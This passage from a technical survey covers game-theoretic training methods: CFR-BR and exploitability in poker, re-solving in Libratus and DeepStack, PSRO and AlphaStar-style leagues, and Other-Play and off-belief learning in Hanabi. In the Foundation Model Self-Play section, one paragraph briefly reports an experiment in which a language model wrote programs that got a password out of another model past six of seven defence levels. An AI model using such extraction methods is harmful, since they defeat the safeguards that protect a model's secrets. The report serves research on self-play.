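The 2012 study turned the proof into a practical method, CFR-BR. The agent learns by counterfactual regret minimisation within an abstraction, while its opponent plays a best response in the unabstracted game on each training iteration. A best response never has positive regret, so the agent's average policy approaches the least exploitable policy that the abstraction can represent.

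Computing a complete best response on every iteration would take far too long. The opponent therefore learns by regret minimisation in the first two betting rounds, and computes a best response only for the part of the game that follows a randomly drawn set of public cards. With 48 processors, the opponent needs about 1 gigabyte of memory. An unrestricted opponent that used ordinary regret minimisation throughout would need 140 terabytes.

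| Abstraction | Ordinary solving | CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets per round | 289 | 61 |
| Hyperborean 2011, 5.8 billion information sets | 104 | 41 |

A policy with only two buckets per round, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, had an exploitability of 218, lower than that of five of the seven 2010 programs in the earlier table.

The CFR-BR policies were safer but did worse in matches. In the first two abstractions, they lost between 17 and 26 per hand to the ordinary policies from the same abstraction. They also lost more than the ordinary policies did to a program with a much larger abstraction. CFR-BR trains policies against an opponent with full knowledge, and competition entries are much weaker.

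In a later run of CFR-BR, Johanson's group merged no strategically different hands until the final betting round and used about two terabytes of memory. Exploitability fell to 26.6, but the target for calling the game solved was 1. Johanson writes that this result convinced the group that abstraction at that scale would not be enough.

### A quick test for no-limit programs

Even the accelerated calculation is infeasible in no-limit hold'em. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead introduces a simple opponent, local best response, that has access to the tested program's policy. It plays as follows.

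1. Give equal probability to every hand the program could hold.
2. After each of the program's actions, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using how often the program would take that action with each hand.
3. For each possible bet, calculate the expected winnings if nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, or fold if none is above zero.

Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling, $a$ the size of the raise, $f$ the probability that the program folds to it, and $w$ the probability of winning if it does not. The estimate in step 3 is

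$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

The assumption about later betting is crude, but the test opponent always plays legal poker, so on average it cannot win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested two earlier entries from the University of Alberta, along with Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. Slumbot had lost only about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the winner, and Act1 only about 17 to the other two. The last column shows a fifth program, which played with smaller stacks. It merged no hands but allowed only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything.

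| Test opponent's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than three big blinds per hand in at least one version of the test, while folding every hand would have lost only 0.75. The competition winner was not available for testing, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too. A tournament among programs that share the same kind of abstraction rarely exposes this weakness, because few entrants are designed to look for it.

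The second row shows that most of the losses came from merging hands, because the programs' own abstractions almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, which therefore needed no rounding. The program without card abstraction was instead vulnerable to unfamiliar bet sizes. A perfect opponent limited to the program's four actions could win only 90 per hand, but unfamiliar bet sizes raised its losses to 2,403. Choosing at random between nearby bet sizes, a common refinement of rounding, reduced this only to about 1,981.

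With four actions, local best response lost 536 per hand to the same program, even though a true best response would have beaten it. So while a large win for local best response proves that a program is exploitable, a program that beats it may still be exploitable.

### Solving the whole game

One option is to solve the full game without abstraction, as Johanson and his colleagues did for limit hold'em in 2015. They merged only hands that are strategically identical. The computation took 900 years of processor time over about three months, and the resulting policy takes up 11 terabytes. Because they solved the real game, the equilibrium guarantee applies against any opponent, apart from a very small remaining error. Nobody can do this for no-limit hold'em, which is more than 10¹⁴⁰ times larger.

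### Re-solving the current position

A program can also work out each decision when it arises, as chess programs do. Hidden information makes this harder, because the best play in one position can depend on what would have happened in others. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. That player can either sell the coin, gaining 0.50 for heads or losing 0.50 for tails, or play on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side, and the first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

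If the second player always guesses heads, the first player sells when the coin lands heads, plays on when it lands tails, and averages 0.75. The second player does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. Playing on then earns the first player as much as selling, whichever side came up, and the first player averages 0. If the two sale prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing position itself would be the same.

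A simple form of re-solving assumes that the opponent has followed a particular policy so far. Suppose the second player assumes that the first plays on three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Heads is then more likely, so the second player always guesses heads, and the first player can respond by playing on only with tails. Safe re-solving prevents this by adding an option for each hand the opponent might hold. The opponent can leave the position and collect what they could have earned with that hand against the old policy. The new policy must make entering the position no more attractive than leaving. It then cannot be more exploitable than the old policy.

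Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, the first program to defeat top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em. Libratus started from the solution to an abstraction, then solved more detailed versions of the positions it reached during play. When an opponent made a bet that the abstraction left out, the program could add that bet and calculate a reply instead of rounding the bet to one in the abstraction.

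DeepStack, a program by Moravčík and colleagues, keeps only two lists between decisions rather than storing a policy for the whole game. One list gives the probability that the program itself would hold each hand, and the other gives an upper limit on what the opponent could earn with each of theirs.

1. At each decision, re-solve from the actual cards and pot, using both lists, and choose an action from the result.
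2. Update the program's own probabilities by Bayes' rule, and take the opponent's new limits from the solution for the chosen action.
3. When a public card appears, take the limits for that card from the last solution and rule out hands that have become impossible.
4. When the opponent acts, leave both lists unchanged.

An unusual bet needs no translation, because the next calculation starts from the real pot. To avoid calculating to the end of every hand, a neural network estimates the value of later positions. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is below $\epsilon$ and each re-solve uses $T$ iterations, exploitability is less than

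$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. To decide within five seconds, however, the program considers only two or three bet sizes plus an all-in bet when it looks ahead, and this shortcut voids the proof. The evidence for the version that actually played is therefore experimental. It beat professional players over 44,000 hands, and the researchers found it much harder to exploit than programs based on abstraction.

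### Abstraction since 2025

*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) combines abstraction with re-solving. It trains neural networks to build the smaller game from experience. Solving this whole learnt game sometimes gave a more exploitable policy than re-solving during play. This happened mainly where the network that estimates later values was more accurate than the learnt abstraction, so it could correct some of the abstraction's errors.

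Language models can help choose which hands to merge. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a description of a game and asked it to propose features, such as how easily a hand could be overtaken, and to score every hand on them. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the hands into buckets. In two no-limit hold'em positions with one card to come, using 100 of these buckets reduced exploitability by an average of 62 per cent compared with buckets based on average hand strength. With 20 buckets, exploitability was 28 per cent higher than with buckets based on average hand strength. A method that calculates exactly how hands might improve did better than the language model's buckets in the only comparison, which used 50 buckets. Li and Huang measured exploitability with a best response in the unabstracted position, so their figures would include the effect of any overfitting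 to the abstraction. They did not test a policy for the whole game.

### More than two players

All these guarantees require two players with opposed interests. With three or more players, even an exact solution of the full game would not protect an agent from unfamiliar opponents, as in the earlier example of the three-player vote. A developer can still calculate how much one opponent would gain by changing policy, but a small gain does not limit how much the agent could lose when several opponents differ from those it expected.

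The methods can still work well in practice. Li and Huang list a 2019 program for multiplayer poker among the superhuman systems that combine regret minimisation, abstraction and solving during play. Its strength was shown in experiments against particular opponents, and no calculation like the one for limit hold'em can turn those results into a bound on its losses against others.

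## Training against a growing pool of opponents

In self-play, an agent can forget how to beat opponents it no longer plays. One remedy is to keep the agent's earlier policies in a pool and continue training against them. The developer then has to decide how often the agent plays each member of the pool, and whether to add opponents from outside the agent's own training.

### One loop behind several methods

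Fictitious play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) all repeat the same four steps.

1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and enter the average results in a payoff table.
2. Choose a meta-strategy, which is a probability distribution over the policies in the pool.
3. Train a best response to an opponent that draws a policy from the meta-strategy at the start of each game.
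4. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 1.

If the two players have different roles, each has its own pool and trains against the other's meta-strategy. The meta-strategy stays fixed during step 3, so each player can train with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The methods differ mainly in step 2. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, gives every earlier policy equal weight, so it does not need the payoff table. Double oracle treats the choice of a policy from the pool as a small game and uses an equilibrium of that game. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces double oracle to 2003 work on automated planning. PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, allows any rule for choosing the meta-strategy. It also estimates payoffs from sample games and trains approximate best responses, so it can handle games too large for exact calculation.

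Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to run double oracle by hand. The table starts from a pool that holds only Rock, which both players share.

| Round | Pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best response | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | ⅓ each | None does better than the rest | 0 |

When only Rock and Paper are available, Paper beats Rock and draws with itself, so both players choose Paper. Scissors beats Paper, so it is added to the pool. The equilibrium is then to play all three with equal probability. No policy earns more than 0 against that mixture, so the procedure stops. A learner that responded only to the latest policy would answer Scissors with Rock and start the cycle again.

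Fictitious play approaches the same mixture more slowly. After adding Rock and Paper, it responds to an even mixture of the two. Paper earns ½ and Scissors earns 0, so it adds Paper again. If ties always go to the action it did not add last, its exploitability after $n$ rounds is $1/n$, so reaching 0.01 takes 100 rounds. Lanctot and colleagues point out that equal weighting does not account for how well each policy does, so the mixture can shift only when fictitious play adds the same response repeatedly.

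In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle with exact best responses always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. It stops only when no policy, inside or outside the pool, improves on the meta-strategy. But it may have to add every policy first, as it did here. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a proof that some sequential games take exponentially many rounds. However, Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many games use only a small share of the possible policies.

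Exploitability also does not always fall steadily. In the example, it stayed at 1 until the last round, and in some games it rises during training. A variant called anytime PSRO avoids this by choosing the mixture of pool policies that is least exploitable in the full game. For a pool of Rock and Paper, that mixture is ⅓ Rock and ⅔ Paper, which loses at most ⅓ per round on average, whereas always playing Paper can lose 1. Anytime PSRO finds the mixture by training it against an unrestricted best responder, as CFR-BR does in poker.

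The equilibrium guarantee applies only to the mixture. Rock, Paper and Scissors each lose every round to some opponent, so the developer has to deploy the whole pool and draw a policy from it for each game.

### What an equilibrium mixture leaves out

With suitable weights, the loop turns into several older training methods.

| Weights on the other player's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
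| All on the policy that is still learning | Independent learning, including ordinary self-play |
| All on the latest finished policy | Iterated best response |
| Equal on every finished policy | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

An equilibrium may assign zero probability to most policies in the pool. In round 2 of the example, the meta-strategy was all Paper, so the new policy never faced Rock and learnt to play Scissors, which loses to Rock. A later round corrected this, but in a large game the developer may run out of time before that happens. If the policies in the mixture never enter some part of the game, the new policy gets no practice there, just as when it trains against one fixed opponent. In a game with several equilibria that follow different conventions, as many cooperative games have, the new policy can overfit to one of them.

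Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum weight. They set the weights with replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary theory under which a policy gains weight when it does better than average. Let $x$ be one player's meta-strategy, $y$ the other's, and $A$ the payoff table. The weight of policy $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\left[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\right]$$

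Here $(Ay)_k$ is the average payoff of policy $k$, and $x^{\top}Ay$ is the average payoff of the mixture. After each small step, the algorithm moves the weights to the nearest distribution in which each of the $n$ policies has at least $\gamma/n$. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and a pool of Rock and Paper, the minimum weight is 0.2, so the next policy would train against 80 per cent Paper and 20 per cent Rock.

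The best value of $\gamma$ depends on the goal. In the six-card poker game Leduc hold'em, a $\gamma$ of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, and 0.1 gave the highest winnings against a fixed opponent. Bighashdel and colleagues describe several later methods with the same purpose. One mixes the equilibrium with a uniform distribution, and another stops the replicator dynamics before they reach an equilibrium.

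### Results in laser tag and poker

Ordinary PSRO trains one generation of policies at a time, which is slow. For their main experiments, Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel version that fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. The policy at each level trains against a mixture of the other player's policies up to that level, and the level 0 policy acts at random. The training processes use slightly out-of-date copies of one another's policies, so the result only approximates PSRO.

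They tested this version, with ten levels, in laser tag, where independent learners had done badly in cross-play with partners from other training runs. The table compares the proportion of reward each method lost in cross-play and the score it had left.

| Map | Loss, independent | Loss, pool | Cross-play score, independent | Cross-play score, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 20.03 | 26.63 |
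| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 9.06 | 23.45 |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 5.71 | 15.90 |

The published loss for the pool on small3 is 8.2 per cent, but it is 13.1 per cent when calculated from the printed averages. Either figure is a large improvement, and the cross-play scores also rose. On small4, a pool with three levels reduced the loss to 24.6 per cent, and one with five levels reduced it to 15.6 per cent. Adding five more levels made very little further difference.

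Pool training did worse than independent learning in pathfind, which seems to need no coordination. Agents from separate runs scored 106.3 when paired after independent learning and 91.5 after pool training. Practising with many partners seems to have taken up training time without teaching the agents anything the game required. In both games, the cross-play partners still came from other runs of the same method.

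In Leduc hold'em, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, in which one network learns best responses and another learns their average. The pool methods became less exploitable more quickly at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. The pool methods won more against fixed programs, including a random player and an approximate equilibrium.

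Lanctot and colleagues suggest an explanation for each result. Neural fictitious self-play learns an average policy for every situation, including those late in a hand, while the pool methods choose among whole policies. But some of those policies have trained against a range of weaker opponents and can adjust when an opponent makes a familiar mistake. The exploitability result therefore matters more to a developer who expects deliberate attack, and the winnings matter more to one who expects ordinary, flawed opponents.

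### Reducing the cost

PSRO needs a great many games to train each best response and to fill the payoff table. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the table has $K^n$ cells. At 20 policies per player, that is 400 cells for two players and 8,000 for three.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, removed the need for a payoff table. In their method, the opponent's mixture shifts towards the pool members that do best against the new policy while that policy is still learning. They report that the method ran 50 times faster and used a tenth of the data in two small poker games, with similar exploitability.

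A more recent method needs fewer games to train the best responses. In ordinary PSRO, each player's new policy needs its own set of games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) let all players follow their current meta-strategies, recorded the games and trained every player's new policy on the same records.

The simplest version worked in the tiny game of Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc hold'em. The records covered only what the current policies do, so they contained little information about what would happen after a different move. The researchers then had each player use the new policy it was still training for half of the recording time. This brought exploitability close to ordinary PSRO's while using half as many training games. Replacing every tenth round with an ordinary PSRO round closed most of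 the remaining gap.

They also prove that the method ends at an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ by changing policy. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the best responses, $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, and $\delta$ is the share of time spent exploring. At the setting that worked best, $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is $\varepsilon + R$. This guarantees nothing, because no player can gain more than $R$ under any policies. The support for this setting comes from experiments with three training runs per method, which measured exploitability and did not include held-out opponents.

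### Leagues and exploiters

AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, is the best-known program trained against a pool of opponents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program reached the game's top league without any restrictions on the game. The program first learnt to imitate human players, then improved in a "league" of agents with different roles. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three kinds of agent, with one set for each of the game's three races.

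- Main agents train against themselves and every other member of the league, including saved earlier versions. The final program is a main agent.
- Main exploiters train only against current and earlier main agents.
- League exploiters train against all members of the league.

A main exploiter can specialise in one obscure weakness of the main agent, even if its trick would fail against everyone else. The main agent's copies are trained to beat the whole league, so they gain little from specialising in this way. When a main exploiter succeeds, the league saves a copy of it, and the main agent has to learn a defence. According to Zhang and colleagues, main exploiters then start again from their initial parameters, which lets them look for a different weakness, and league exploiters sometimes do the same. Training the extra agents takes considerably more compute.

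AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to the learner's win rate $x$ against each, instead of computing an equilibrium of the league. One version gives each opponent a weight of $x(1-x)$, which favours even matches. Another favours the hardest opponents, for example with a weight of $(1-x)^2$. Suppose the learner wins 90, 50 and 10 per cent of its games against three opponents. Under the first rule, they make up 21, 58 and 21 per cent of its training games, and under the second, 1, 23 and 76 per cent. Favouring even matches suits a weak learner, which would lose almost every game against the hardest opponents and learn little from them.

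Both rules need only the learner's own results, not a table of results for the whole pool. They also change the goal of training. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which applied league training to simulated football, explains that the main agent tries to beat everyone in the pool, while an equilibrium-based method responds only to a selected subset. But if the pool contains a cycle that no single policy can beat, the main agent cannot beat every opponent in it.

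*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. That rating reflects the human data and the network design as well as the league, so it does not show how much the exploiters contributed. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, found that exploiters trained towards specified goals were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and across the league.

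### Measuring the diversity of a pool

A large pool helps little if its members are nearly identical. The many proposed measures of diversity fall into two groups. Behavioural measures compare what policies do, such as how often they reach each situation and which actions they take there. Response measures compare the policies' results against the same opponents.

Effective diversity, by Balduzzi and colleagues, is a response measure. Let $p$ be an equilibrium mixture of the pool and $A_{ij}$ the payoff to policy $i$ against policy $j$. The measure counts only the wins:

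$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j \max(A_{ij},0)$$

For Rock, Paper and Scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins worth 1, and each has probability 1/9, so $d = ⅓$. Adding ten more copies of Rock does not change this, because the copies share Rock's weight in the equilibrium. A pool of Rock and Paper scores 0, since its equilibrium contains only Paper. Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a training rule to go with this measure, in which each policy trains only against the equilibrium opponents that it already beats or draws with. Different policies then develop different strengths instead of all moving towards the same compromise.

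Other methods add a diversity bonus to the reward for a new policy. One bonus measures how far the policy's results are from the nearest results a mixture of the existing pool could produce. This bonus can favor a policy that is different but useless. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, Dud, which loses 2 to each of the others, and the pool held Rock and Paper. Against those two opponents, Scissors earns −1 and 1, while Dud earns −2 and −2. The distance is 2.12 for Scissors and 2.24 for Dud, so Dud counts as slightly more diverse.

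Adding Scissors to the pool reduces the exploitability of the best available mixture from ⅓ to 0, while adding Dud leaves it at ⅓. In practice the ordinary reward would count heavily against Dud, but a bonus can still favour policies that don't make the pool less exploitable. Bighashdel and colleagues report that researchers raised this objection in 2023 and proposed judging a pool by the exploitability of its best mixture. This exploitability is hard to compute in a large game, which is one reason developers use simpler measures.

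*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) tested the value of diversity with policies that a language model wrote as computer programs. In the game, Car Tag, a fast pursuer that cannot turn sharply chases a slower but more agile evader for up to 1,000 steps. GPT-4o wrote 250 policies for each side under four methods.

- Ordinary self-play kept one policy per side and asked the model to improve it after seeing the result of a match.
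- Novelty search kept every policy that was new, however badly it played.
- A quality-diversity method kept new kinds of policy, and replaced an existing one when a similar policy did better.
- A control method repeatedly asked for a new policy without showing the model any results.

The programs ranged from simple rules to search algorithms and methods that predict the opponent's next position. The quality-diversity method produced the best combination of variety and average strength. Novelty search also covered a wide range, but it had trouble producing good evaders. Dharna and colleagues then held a tournament among the best policies from each method and some human-written ones. Only the quality-diversity method had strong policies on both sides, but ordinary self-play produced the highest-rated evader, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Searching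 for diversity therefore produced a more varied pool in this game, but it is unclear whether it also produced a better champion.

Even the control method produced good pursuers, perhaps because the model already knew standard solutions. Feedback mattered more in a second experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs to extract a password from another language model behind seven levels of defence. All three methods that used earlier results got past the first six levels, while the control method never got past levels five, six or seven. Both models date from 2024, and current ones might well write stronger policies.

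### Keeping outsiders in the pool

As a pool fills up with saved versions of the agent, it can offer as narrow a range of opponents as ordinary self-play. Two recent projects mixed opponents from outside the agent's own training with its earlier versions and examined the effect.

*PoolFlip* is a cyber-defence game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource over 100 steps. A player gains 1 point for each step in control, loses 2 for seizing the resource, and loses 1 for checking who holds it. Waiting has no penalty. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a defender must work out when an attack is likely. The researchers used Flip-PSRO to train defenders against five scripted attackers, including one that strikes at regular intervals and one that strikes in bursts.

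The pool of attackers stayed the same throughout the main experiments. After each round of training, Flip-PSRO only changed how often the defender met each attacker, giving more games to the harder ones. Two versions measured difficulty by how often the defender failed to hold the resource for at least 50 or 70 per cent of a game. The table shows average rewards against the five training attackers and against seven new variants with different timings. The first row shows results for a defender that trained against the attackers one after another.

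| Training | Training attackers | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Equal weights | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| More weight on difficult attackers, 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| More weight on difficult attackers, 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

Specialist defenders, each trained against a single attacker, averaged 40.0 points per game against that attacker. The best general defender averaged about 9 points less across all five attackers. Its lead over the defender trained on one attacker after another grew from 7.9 points against familiar attackers to 18.1 against new ones. Most of the gain against new attackers came from mixing the attackers in training. Changing the weights added another 5 points with the 50 per cent target, but the 70 per cent target lowered the score by 7, even though it had helped slightly in training.

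The new variants belonged to the same families as the training attackers, so they did not test the defenders against an unfamiliar kind of attack. The defenders also did better when the interval between an attacker's strikes was a multiple of the one they had trained on. The best defender earned 45.9 against attackers that struck every eight steps and 29.6 against those that struck every six.

In a further experiment, the researchers added the defender's earlier versions to the pool and greatly reduced the penalty for checking. The defender's rewards against the scripted attackers fell as it trained to beat its earlier versions. When two trained versions played each other, both checked constantly and took the resource back whenever they lost it, which led to a stalemate. The researchers expect self-play to be more useful in games with more possible actions.

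*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, using a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. Players lose if they draw the exploding card without a card to defuse it, and neither sees the other's hand. Each agent played 1.25 million training games against a pool of fixed opponents and saved versions of itself, with a new version added every 10,000 games. The rule for choosing opponents favoured evenly matched ones.

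Without further controls, saved versions gradually come to make up most of such a pool. One training recipe therefore set a floor by reserving 40 per cent of opponent choices for the fixed opponents. These opponents could also be picked in the remaining choices, so they still accounted for close to 60 per cent of training games at the end of training. An otherwise identical recipe had no floor. The table compares how agents from all five recipes did against two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, and in a tournament among the 20 highest-rated trained agents.

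| Training pool, besides saved versions | Agents in the top 20 | Wins against the language models | Average tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied fixed opponents, with floor | 3 | 92.7% | 17.7 |
| Fixed opponents from one algorithm, GRPO | 9 | 88.4% | 5.4 |
| Random player only | 2 | 87.6% | 10.0 |
| Fixed opponents from one algorithm, PPO | 1 | 87.0% | 18.0 |
| Varied fixed opponents, no floor | 5 | 85.2% | 14.0 |

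The agents trained with the floor did best against the language models, but finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the tournament. Ananda Kumar proposes that agents which mostly play their own saved versions become good at beating similar agents, while those that keep meeting fixed opponents learn to handle different styles. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment included only one size of floor, and there is no record of how often agents trained with the same recipe but no floor met fixed opponents.

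Of the four opponents that Ananda Kumar counts as outside ones, only the two language models were absent from the agents' training pool, which included the random player and the rule-based program. The agents with the floor did best against all four, but neither language model played this game well. Against the random player, Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games and Gemma-4-31B won 66 per cent. The agents with the floor may therefore have learned to punish weak play instead of becoming better prepared for unfamiliar opponents in general. A strong program from another project would be a better test.

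The comparison also rests on only two training runs, which used the same random seed. The three agents with the floor are saved versions from one run, and the five without it are saved versions from the other. The difference of 7.5 percentage points between the two recipes is too large to come from luck in the card games, but repeating the training might give a different result. All the agents also moved first in every training game, although they moved second in half of the test games.

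The same results suggest that rank within the pool is a poor basis for choosing a final agent. Among the 20 agents in the tournament, rank against the other agents was almost unrelated to rank against the language models, with a correlation of −0.12. The champion was an exception, winning all 19 of its tournament matches and 92.2 per cent of its games against the language models, a statistical tie with the agents trained with the floor. A developer can look for such an agent by testing several saved versions against outsiders, as long as they keep another group of outsiders unused until the final test.

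## Training to cooperate with unfamiliar partners

Both players in a cooperative game want the same result, but they can still fail if each has learnt a different way of reaching it, like the drivers in the earlier example who had settled on opposite sides of the road. To avoid this, an agent needs either to learn a convention that strangers would also arrive at or to practise adapting to other players' conventions.

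### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. They receive the lever's reward if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine of the levers are identical and give a reward of 1.0, while the tenth gives 0.9.

| What both strangers do | Chance of a match | Expected score |
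|---|---|---|
| Pull one of the nine 1.0 levers | 1/9 | 0.11 |
| Pull any of the ten levers at random | 1/10 | 0.10 |
| Pull the 0.9 lever | 1 | 0.90 |

The 0.9 lever is the best choice because both players can pick it out without having agreed on anything, and it would still be the best if it paid only 0.12. Self-play that maximises the team's score would never choose it, because two agents that train together can settle on the same 1.0 lever and earn more. In 30 training runs, self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but could not coordinate with agents from other runs.

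Two people might solve the original problem by both pulling the leftmost lever. Hu and colleagues exclude cues such as position, so the agents can use only the rules and payoffs. The difficulty also depends on there being several equally good conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which applies these tests to language models, had to make the payoffs of a tiny card game symmetric before the game posed a coordination problem.

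### Other-Play

Other-Play modifies self-play so that an agent cannot benefit from an arbitrary choice. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel it without changing the rules or payoffs. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Training then repeats three steps.

1. Draw a random symmetry for each player at the start of a game.
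2. Show each player the game under its own relabelling, and translate its actions back into the original labels.
3. Update the policy from the shared reward, as in ordinary self-play.

Let $\Phi$ be the set of symmetries, $u$ the shared payoff, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ the second player's policy after relabelling. Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[u(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

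An agent that always pulls its third lever now earns 1/9 on average, because its partner's third lever could be any of the nine. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling, so the agent learns to pull it. Hu and colleagues prove that if two developers share no labels and one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

Their main test was Hanabi, in which players build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. Players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight tokens on a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

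Agents trained by self-play can give hints arbitrary meanings that partners from other training runs don't share. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play discourages such conventions by shuffling the colours during training, which works because the rules treat all colours alike. It cannot shuffle the numbers, because their order matters.

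The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds. Agents trained with SAD, a self-play method, averaged 23.97 with themselves (self-play) and 2.52 with one another (cross-play). Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding training to predict whether their own cards were playable instead raised it to 17.65. Using both raised it to 22.07 and barely changed the self-play score.

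Relabelling the colours does not remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well however the colours are relabelled. Other-Play also needs the game's symmetries as an input, and finding them is computationally hard (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022). *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, the paper that raises this problem, avoids the need for symmetries by training a sequence of agents, each responding to the one before it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling.

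### Off-belief learning

A player usually infers something from a partner's choice of move, but the inference is only as accurate as the player's idea of the partner's policy. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes these inferences and then brings them back in controlled steps. The agent learns a policy $\pi_1$ as though a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had made all past moves and $\pi_1$ would make all future ones. If $\pi_0$ is random, an agent given a hint that a card is green concludes only that the card is green.

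The effect appears in a small game where Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can then guess which pet it is, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or stop for 0.5 points.

In self-play, the pair learns a code such as "light on means dog" and earns 10. Half of the separately trained agents learn the opposite code, so agents who haven't trained together score 10 in about half their games and −10 in the rest. In off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had acted at random, so he learns nothing from it and stops for 0.5. Alice's best move is then to remove the barrier, which earns 5 (10 minus 5 for removing it) with any partner trained in the same way.

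In general, let $\tau$ be everything a player has observed so far, and $Q(a \mid \tau)$ the expected score for action $a$ if $\pi_0$ produced the past and everyone follows $\pi_1$ from now on. The method looks for the policy

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau) \propto e^{Q(a \mid \tau)/T}$$

where $T$ is a small positive number that controls randomness. Only one policy satisfies this equation. At the last move of the game, $\pi_0$ alone determines what the player believes about the hidden cards, which fixes every $Q$ and therefore the policy there. The values one move earlier are then fixed too, and so on back to the start. Two developers who use the same $\pi_0$ and $T$ should therefore reach the same policy without consulting each other. The proof requires players to take turns. When two drivers choose a side of the road at the same moment, the method could settle on either side.

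The developer can train a level 2 agent by repeating the process with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy. This agent assumes its partner's past moves were sensible, so if the partner passes up an apparently good play, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives each agent's score when paired with a network that imitates human games from an online platform.

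| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play, with card prediction | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

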